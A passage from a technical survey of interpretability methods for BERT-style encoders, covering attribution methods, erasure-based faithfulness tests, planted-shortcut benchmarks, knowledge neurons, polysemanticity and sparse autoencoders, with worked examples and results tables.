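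Most attribution methods need inputs that can change by small amounts. Words can't, so the methods work on the starting vectors instead. In BERT-base this gives 768 contributions per token, which most methods add up into one score. In the examples below, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are input numbers from two different words.

### From the gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every input number. To get one score per token, researchers often take the L2 norm of the token's gradient vector. The norm is never negative, so it shows how sensitive $f$ is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers $f$.

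Gradient times input multiplies the derivative for each input by that input's value, which gives $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear function, this is exactly what each input adds to the output. If $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 2), the contributions are 3 and 2, which sum to $f = 5$.

Both methods fail where the function is flat. Suppose a sentence contains two words that reveal a plural subject, and either one is enough:

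$$f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$$

At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change to either number leaves $f$ at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Leaving out either word doesn't change $f$ either, because $f(0, 1)$ and $f(1, 0)$ are also 1. Yet the two words together raise $f$ from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

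$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

With the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f$ is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, $f$ rises and the derivative with respect to each input is 1. After that, $f$ is flat and both derivatives are 0. The integral for each input is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Multiplying by $x_i - x_i' = 1$ leaves 0.5, so each word gets half the credit.

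The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between $f(1, 1)$ and $f(0, 0)$. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

It holds for almost any network, because the small changes in $f$ along a path add up to the total change. It also provides a check on the calculation. A program cannot compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. With five points in the example ($\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), only two gradients are 1, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

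Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), again with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Another method adds the inputs one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and assigns 0.5 to each input. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some evaluations use completeness as a measure of faithfulness, although methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically.

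### What stands for a missing word

The choice of baseline can change which word looks more important. In the example with $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, suppose the baseline is (0.5, 0), perhaps because the vector chosen to represent "no word" resembles the first word. The sum now starts at 0.5 and reaches the limit a third of the way along the line. The first word gets 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 and the second gets 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, twice as much, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

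A black picture is a natural baseline for images, while for text Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a complete lack of importance. However, no token corresponds to this vector. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), integrated gradients highlighted no discernible pattern, which the paper tentatively attributes to the zero baseline.

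The other common baselines are the vectors for [PAD], which fills up short texts, and [MASK]. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for [MASK] because training teaches the model to treat it as a stand-in for any word, while the untrained vector for [PAD] could by chance be close to that of a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the model's output on inputs containing only [MASK] or only [PAD], which should ideally be close to zero. At a length of 50 tokens the output was 0.08 for [MASK] and 0.69 for [PAD], but for a single token it was about 1.4 for both. In practice, users often replace only the words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves [CLS], [SEP] and [PAD] unchanged in the baseline, so their scores are zero.

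A baseline can contain information even when its output is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a picture of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions measured from this baseline would partly reflect the microscope. In the cabinet sentence, the baseline output may not be near zero. If [MASK] replaces every word, BERT may still prefer "is" to "are" because "is" is more common. The attributions would then add up to the difference between $f$ and that default preference instead of to $f$.

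### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats this for each layer until it reaches the input. It doesn't require the user to choose a baseline. In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to output $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. If $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$, the input receives

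$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the share that constant terms absorb, a property called conservation.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient times input is a form of relevance propagation that breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. One is the rescaling step (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by the standard deviation. It turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). If $f$ is the second number of the result, small changes to the input leave it at 1. Gradient times input therefore assigns zero relevance to both input numbers, even though $f$ is 1.

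The solution is to treat the standard deviation as a constant while computing the explanation. The standard deviation of (1, 3) is 1, so $f$ becomes $x_2$ minus the mean, or $(x_2 - x_1)/2$. The contributions are now −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the output of 1.

The other part is attention, where changing a token affects both its value vector and the attention weights. Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants too. Implementing this only requires blocking the gradient at these two places and then running ordinary gradient times input.

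A test on transformer classifiers started with a text of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words in order of relevance. A better ranking should raise the probability of the correct class sooner. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, the average score was 0.664 for a random order, 0.713 for attention rollout and 0.847 for gradient times input. Nearly all of the improvement over gradient times input came from holding the rescaling step constant, which raised the score to 0.907 on its own. Holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, and doing both gave 0.908.

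Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, and the names with the strongest negative effect included "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan".

An explanation that treats attention weights as constants ignores why a head attended to a word. AttnLRP, a variant that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, includes this information. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, AttnLRP splits the relevance of the product of an attention weight and a value vector equally between the two. The weight's half then passes through the softmax to the query and the key.

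The equal split makes AttnLRP violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6.

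That requirement is debatable for a method meant to show how a model reaches its output, since two networks can reach the same output by different steps. But a different order of multiplication is hardly a difference in reasoning, so it shouldn't change the explanation. In a small attention network without softmax, You et al. found that the scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. They could not run the same test on BERT because its softmax prevents such regrouping.

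### Removing the words an attribution picks out

If an attribution is right, removing the words with the highest scores should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned this idea into two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class, $r$ the words the attribution selects, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

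$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the important words, and sufficiency should be low, because these words alone should be enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without the selected words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid choosing a single cut-off.

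They applied both measures to a classifier that combined BERT with a recurrent layer, and also measured how well each ranking agreed with the words that people had marked as evidence. One of the methods was LIME, which removes random words many times and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. These are the results for film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
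|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The three methods' ranking by agreement with people was the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness. This supports treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties. But LIME has an advantage in the comprehensiveness test because it computes its scores by removing words, which is also how the test evaluates them.

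The model can also cause a poor result. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which examines attributions for BERT and ModernBERT, expects faithfulness to be hard to detect when a model doesn't rely on specific words. Erasure tests are still the usual way to argue for a new method. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) used them to compare its method with five others on DistilBERT and RoBERTa and reported the best results for its own, but the five did not include integrated gradients or relevance propagation.

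Another common standard is leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in $f$. You et al. compared several methods against it on a BERT-base model fine-tuned on film reviews. On the short sentences, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for the method of Ali et al., 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients.

However, leave-one-out is a doubtful standard. In the example with $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, it gives both words a score of zero. The study's erasure tests suggest the same weakness. They score a method by how much more damage it does to remove the most relevant tokens first than to remove the least relevant first. On long reviews, leave-one-out scored 3.14, well below AttnLRP (6.36) and the method of Ali and colleagues (6.75), so both methods apparently ranked words for removal in groups better than the standard did.

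### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting "keys" from the cabinet sentence leaves "The to the cabinet [MASK] on the table". If BERT's output changes, "keys" may have been important, or BERT may behave erratically on a string unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for images in 2017 and cited it as a reason to judge methods by their mathematical properties instead. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations should rely on altered inputs of a kind the model has been trained on.

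The objection also applies to the attributions themselves. LIME and leave-one-out both run the model on texts with missing words. Integrated gradients uses points between two vectors, such as those for [MASK] and "keys", and these points don't correspond to any token. A variant called discretized integrated gradients follows a curved path to stay closer to the vectors of real tokens.

Replacing words with [MASK] can give BERT unfamiliar inputs, because BERT saw only about 15% of tokens hidden or altered during its original training, while erasure tests hide up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning does not use [MASK] at all, so the model may also forget how to handle it. Another option is to remove the words from the training data as well and train a new model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) argues that this takes a lot of computation, can reveal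 the correct label through the pattern of removals, and tests a different model from the one that needs explaining.

Madsen and colleagues propose changing the fine-tuning. Half of the examples in each batch remain intact. For each of the rest, the training program picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and hides that share of the tokens. They tested this on RoBERTa with 16 datasets and five seeds for each. Performance on intact texts did not fall, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa also sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

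One test of whether masked texts had become familiar to the models was to hide every token. This leaves only the text's length as information, so a model should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common class. Normally fine-tuned models did worse than this, while those trained with masking reached that level. A second, statistical test compared the hidden states for a masked text with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing does not prove that the inputs are familiar, since the test can only detect differences between the hidden states.

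With such a model, they masked the tokens with the highest attribution scores, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. Recomputing matters because masking one of two redundant words makes the other more important. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, performance fell below its level under random masking. The bAbI-2 task consists of artificial stories with questions about them.

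| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring sign | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, ignoring sign | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On SST-2, gradient times input was worse than random, while most of the other methods were clearly better. Some of the differences need careful interpretation. Unlike methods that ignore the sign, those that keep it can mask only the words that support the correct class, which may tip the model towards the wrong one. The search in the last row directly optimises the quantity the test measures, so its high score is expected.

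This answers the unfamiliar-input objection well for anyone who can choose how to fine-tune an encoder, but it doesn't help with a model that someone else has already fine-tuned in the usual way. Madsen and colleagues also could not show that their training makes attributions more faithful, because the erasure test is not valid on an ordinary model, which left them without a comparison.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition of faithfulness, which is relative to a specified set of changes to the input. An attribution must predict the effects of those changes within a given tolerance, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind.

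### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of deleting words by training a model to rely on words they have chosen. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to some of the training texts and set the labels according to a rule. They used three kinds of rule:

- Single token: one token marks the positive class and another the negative class.
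- Token in context: these tokens determine the class only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens occur, and the one that comes first determines the class.

The altered datasets were 20% larger than the originals. To confirm that the models had learned the rules, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts in which only the planted tokens determined the label. BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. In these texts, the planted tokens are therefore almost certainly what the prediction depends on. The score is precision, the share of the highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. For BERT the results were:

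| Method | Short reviews: single / context / pair | Long reviews: single / context / pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 |
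| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |

The simplest method, ranking tokens by the length of their gradient vectors, was the best by a wide margin. It can work even though gradients vanish where a function is flat, because a ranking only requires the gradient to be larger at the planted tokens than elsewhere, and in a real network the gradient is rarely exactly zero. Using the average of the vector's components instead of its length lowered precision to about 0.4.

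Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input, and did so on a third dataset too. This is probably because BERT rescales the starting vectors before the first layer, so shrinking them towards zero makes almost no difference until they are very short. The path from zero then adds little to what the gradient at the input already shows. The [MASK] baseline avoids this problem and usually did better.

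The ranking did not hold for a recurrent network, where gradient times input reached 1.00, 0.76 and 0.92 on short reviews, while gradient length fell to about 0.5 for the two rules that involve several tokens. Methods that succeeded on a simple rule did not always succeed on a harder one. Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. Their results support this use well, although each comes from a single training run, and real shortcuts involve ordinary words rather than the new tokens used in these tests.

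In the masking tests on SST-2, gradient length did much worse than integrated gradients with signs, so its results on planted tokens don't show that it is the best method for explaining BERT in general. Finding a planted token only requires identifying which words the model is sensitive to, while lowering accuracy by masking also requires identifying which words support the correct class.

Grammar can provide a known answer without any changes to the training data. Arras and colleagues took about 29,000 natural sentences from the agreement test and traced the score difference between the two verb forms back to the input words, treating the subject as the correct answer. In BERT-base, gradient length and AttnLRP each ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 77.5% of sentences, compared with 68.8% for relevance propagation with constant attention weights, 29.2% for gradient times input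 and 8.0% for random scores. In BERT-large, AttnLRP did better than gradient length (64.1% against 55.5%).

These figures are harder to interpret than those for planted tokens, because grammar determines which word should matter, but BERT may use other words. A method that always assigned all its relevance to the subject would get a perfect score on this test without examining the model. Even AttnLRP placed only 26% of its positive relevance on the subject in BERT-base. Some of the remainder may be error, but some may be correct, since Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau found that BERT's choice of verb also depends on grammatically irrelevant words.

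## Neurons, clusters and sparse features as units of description

Probes find only properties that a researcher has labelled in advance, and attributions identify only input words. To learn what a hidden state contains without choosing properties first, researchers split it into parts and try to interpret each one. The main candidates are individual neurons, clusters of similar hidden states, and directions that a second network learns.

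### Neurons that seem to hold facts

Some papers use "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers in a hidden state. More often it means one of the 3,072 numbers inside a feed-forward block, after the non-linear function. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons of this kind across its twelve layers. Neuron $k$ has an activation $a_k$, and the block adds up the contributions of all its neurons (leaving out a constant term):

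$$a_k = g(w_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{k=1}^{3072} a_k v_k$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ is 2, the activation is 1.95, and the neuron adds $1.95\,v_k$ to the token's hidden state. If it is −2, the activation is −0.05 and the neuron adds almost nothing. An explanation of a neuron can therefore describe the hidden states that activate it (its input side) or the fixed vector $v_k$ that it adds (its output side).

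Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in BERT-base that express particular facts. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]", they used integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, to attribute the probability of the right word, "Dublin", to each neuron's activation. They repeated this with different wordings of the same fact and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons selected only for strong activation had hardly any effect.

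This is causal evidence, but the first result is less surprising than it looks because the selection and the test measure nearly the same quantity. By completeness, a neuron's score equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron alone to zero.

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether these neurons store knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun, and found neurons that behaved much like those for facts. Changing the neurons shifted the probabilities but often left the top prediction the same. For example, a 29% reduction takes a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may still be the highest in the vocabulary. They also argue that an edited fact should hold when the prompt is rephrased or the relation is reversed, and that edits often fail this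 test. They conclude that feed-forward weights store patterns that help produce certain words, and that this does not amount to knowledge. Their conclusion fits the evidence better, because a neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely after certain words would pass all of the original tests.

### Neurons with several jobs

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If polysemantic neurons are common, a list of what each neuron responds to will be long and hard to interpret, so researchers need another unit of description.

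Early measurements supported this view. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

In an informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. In preliminary checks of the decoder Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributed most of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually come to detect related inputs as well. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

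Each pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. The percentages also depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as a single function, as Cammarata acknowledges. The idea of two poles hardly applies to BERT, whose neuron activations can't go below about −0.17. It would suit ModernBERT better, because each activation in its feed-forward blocks is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative.

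Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined neurons' outputs instead. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts, so this result does not show that each neuron has a single meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which agrees with the criticism of knowledge neurons.

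A third study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This model is a decoder that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

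The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open decoders with the same limit on the loss. The share of neurons a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. An explanation of one prediction that lists 286,000 neurons is not much use, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. The relevant number for a single task may be far smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the computation behind a task can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features.

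The evidence for using neurons as units of description comes from decoders such as Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from an image model, InceptionV1. None of these is a text encoder. The test by Tigges and colleagues would take little compute to run on BERT, using the loss on masked words instead of the loss on the next word. Neurons would still describe only part of a hidden state, because attention heads and the starting vector also add to it.

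### Clusters of similar hidden states

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, grouped whole hidden states instead of splitting them. They ran BERT over news text, collected the hidden states of words in context, and clustered the states of each layer. Their method starts with every state in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. At each step it chooses the pair whose merger adds least to the squared distances between the states and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the increase is

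$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

Merging two single states at a distance of 2 increases the within-cluster sum of squares by ½ × 4 = 2, while merging two clusters of ten states whose centres are equally far apart increases it by 5 × 4 = 20. The method therefore joins stray states to their neighbours long before it joins large groups.

People then inspected the clusters and named what the words in each had in common. Some clusters matched standard categories such as parts of speech. Others, such as kinds of animals or demographic groups, did not fit any existing set of labels, so a probe, which needs labels in advance, could not have found them. Many clusters combined meaning with grammar or word form. Clusters in the lower layers mostly reflected word form, and those in the higher layers reflected relations of meaning. The resulting dataset has 174 concept labels and about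 a million annotated words.

Clustering always returns groups, however, even from data that has none, and people can usually find a name for a list of similar words. The clusters show how the states are arranged, but not whether later layers use the grouping. Each state also belongs to just one cluster, which is a limitation when it records several properties. Suppose the state of "keys" records whether the noun is singular or plural, whether it is a subject or an object, and whether it refers to a lock or a piano. Describing every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clusters. A description that lets several features be active at once needs only three features, one for each property.

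### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a description of this kind to BERT in *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*. They approximated each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary $\Phi$, with strengths $z$ that can't be negative:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, z \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - \Phi z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

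The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the directions, which pushes most of the strengths to exactly zero. They trained one dictionary on hidden states from all the layers and interpreted each direction from the texts that activated it most. Directions that were strong in the lower layers often corresponded to one sense of a word, such as "left" as a form of "leave". Directions that were strong in higher layers corresponded to sentence patterns and, higher still, to patterns over longer stretches of text.

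This method has to solve a new optimisation problem for every hidden state. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that with a small network that computes the strengths, or latent activations, in one step:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on activations. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. With hidden states of 768 numbers, a dictionary might have 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active for any one token.

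A two-dimensional example shows how a vector can hold more features than it has numbers. Place three features at equal angles:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the hidden state is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths of the three features.

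The description becomes less accurate when two features are present. If the first and second both have strength 1, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half their true strength. If all three have strength 1, they add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Storing extra features therefore works only if few of them occur together, which is plausible for language because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

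The penalty is necessary because the same state has many descriptions. The strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both reconstruct (2, 0) perfectly, but their totals are 2 and 5, so the penalty steers training toward the first. Superposition also makes the individual numbers in the state hard to interpret. Each feature's direction has a single meaning, but the first number does not, because it goes up with the first feature and down with either of the others.

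The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It does not measure what the latents mean or how the model uses the hidden state, so both need separate tests.

### Removing concepts from encoders and decoders

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran one such test, comparing clusters, SAEs and their own method on two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa) and two decoders (LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct). Their method learns a codebook, which is a list of vectors, and maps each hidden state to one nearby entry, much as clustering does. The single-layer versions of the codebook and the SAE reconstruct the layer they start from, while the cross-layer versions use states from a lower layer to reconstruct those of a higher one, such as layers 8 and 12 in BERT.

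The test has four steps:

1. Find the token with the highest integrated-gradients score in the text.
2. Look up the concept that each method assigns to that token, such as its cluster centre, its codebook vector or its most active SAE latents.
3. Remove the concept's direction from the vector for the whole text by projection.
4. Measure how much less accurately a probe, trained on the unchanged vectors, predicts the label.

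The table gives the fall in accuracy on film reviews as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Source of the concept | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 6.0 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| Single-layer codebook | 7.6 | 92.8 | 11.3 | 29.6 |
| Single-layer SAE | 10.6 | 74.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Cross-layer SAE | 43.5 | 50.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cross-layer codebook | 35.6 | 93.2 | 13.3 | 30.0 |

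The cross-layer SAE had a large effect on both encoders and almost none on the decoders. The pattern was similar on news articles, where accuracy fell by about 55% for BERT and RoBERTa and rose slightly for Llama and Qwen. On toxic comments, however, accuracy fell by only 7.3% for BERT and rose by 0.6% for RoBERTa, so SAE concepts can fail this test on an encoder too.

The cross-layer codebook performed best in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, clustering in 3, the single-layer codebook in 2 and each of the two SAEs in 1. Garg and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results to concepts splitting across several latents. They found a similar failure on decoders with a different SAE implementation, so a fault in their own SAEs probably doesn't fully explain the results.

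The encoders and decoders in the experiment also differed in their training and in how each text was represented, so the results do not show that encoders are easier to describe with SAEs. BERT and RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on each task, which can concentrate information about the label in a few directions, while Llama and Qwen were only prompted. Each text's vector was the [CLS] state for the encoders, which classification training shapes directly, and the average of all token states for the decoders. One token contributes only 2% of the average in a 50-token text, so a concept taken from that token may have little effect on it. Fine-tuning the decoders as well, and averaging the token states in both groups, would make the comparison fairer.

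The projection also deletes up to ten dimensions for an SAE (the space spanned by the encoder vectors of the ten most active latents), but only one for clusters and codebooks. This gives the SAEs an advantage, and ten dimensions are a larger share of BERT's 768 than of Llama's 4,096. Deleting the single dimension may still remove more of the vector, because a cluster centre is close to an average hidden state and can share a large component with the hidden state of every text.

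The largest falls in accuracy need another explanation. With the cross-layer codebook, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews dropped to 5.9%, although guessing between two classes gives about 50%. To be wrong that often, the probe's input must still contain information about the label. Suppose positive reviews have the vector (2, 1) and negative ones (1, 2), and the probe answers "positive" when the first number is larger. If the concept is (1, 0) for positive reviews and (0, 1) for negative ones, projecting it out leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). The probe now gets every answer wrong, but the two classes are as easy to tell apart as before. A larger fall therefore does not always show that the method has found the information that matters.

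Finally, the changed vector goes to a new probe instead of through the rest of the model. The test therefore shows which directions that probe relies on, but the model may rely on others. The controls were a random direction and another active codebook vector. The chosen vector did more damage than the other codebook vector in 8 of 9 cases, which makes it less likely that any learned direction would have had the same effect, but this does not replace intervening while the model runs.

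Garg and colleagues also asked 14 people to guess the model's prediction from a word cloud for the chosen concept. They were right 78% of the time with codebook concepts and 54% with clusters, though the test used only 19 film-review sentences. The codebook also assigned "entertainment" to one vector in a negative review and to another in a positive one. These vectors partly reflect whether the whole review is positive or negative, which helps people guess the prediction but makes the vectors less useful as descriptions of a word.

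### Dictionaries from different seeds

If an SAE uncovers features that a model really has, two SAEs trained on the same hidden states should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. This threshold is demanding, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04.

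Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small decoder, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and was still about 35% with nine. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had an explanation score of 0.865 out of 1 but no close counterpart in a second dictionary. One dictionary can therefore miss features that another finds, so a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

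Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent $i$ in a reference dictionary, they computed the share of the $N = 95$ others that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

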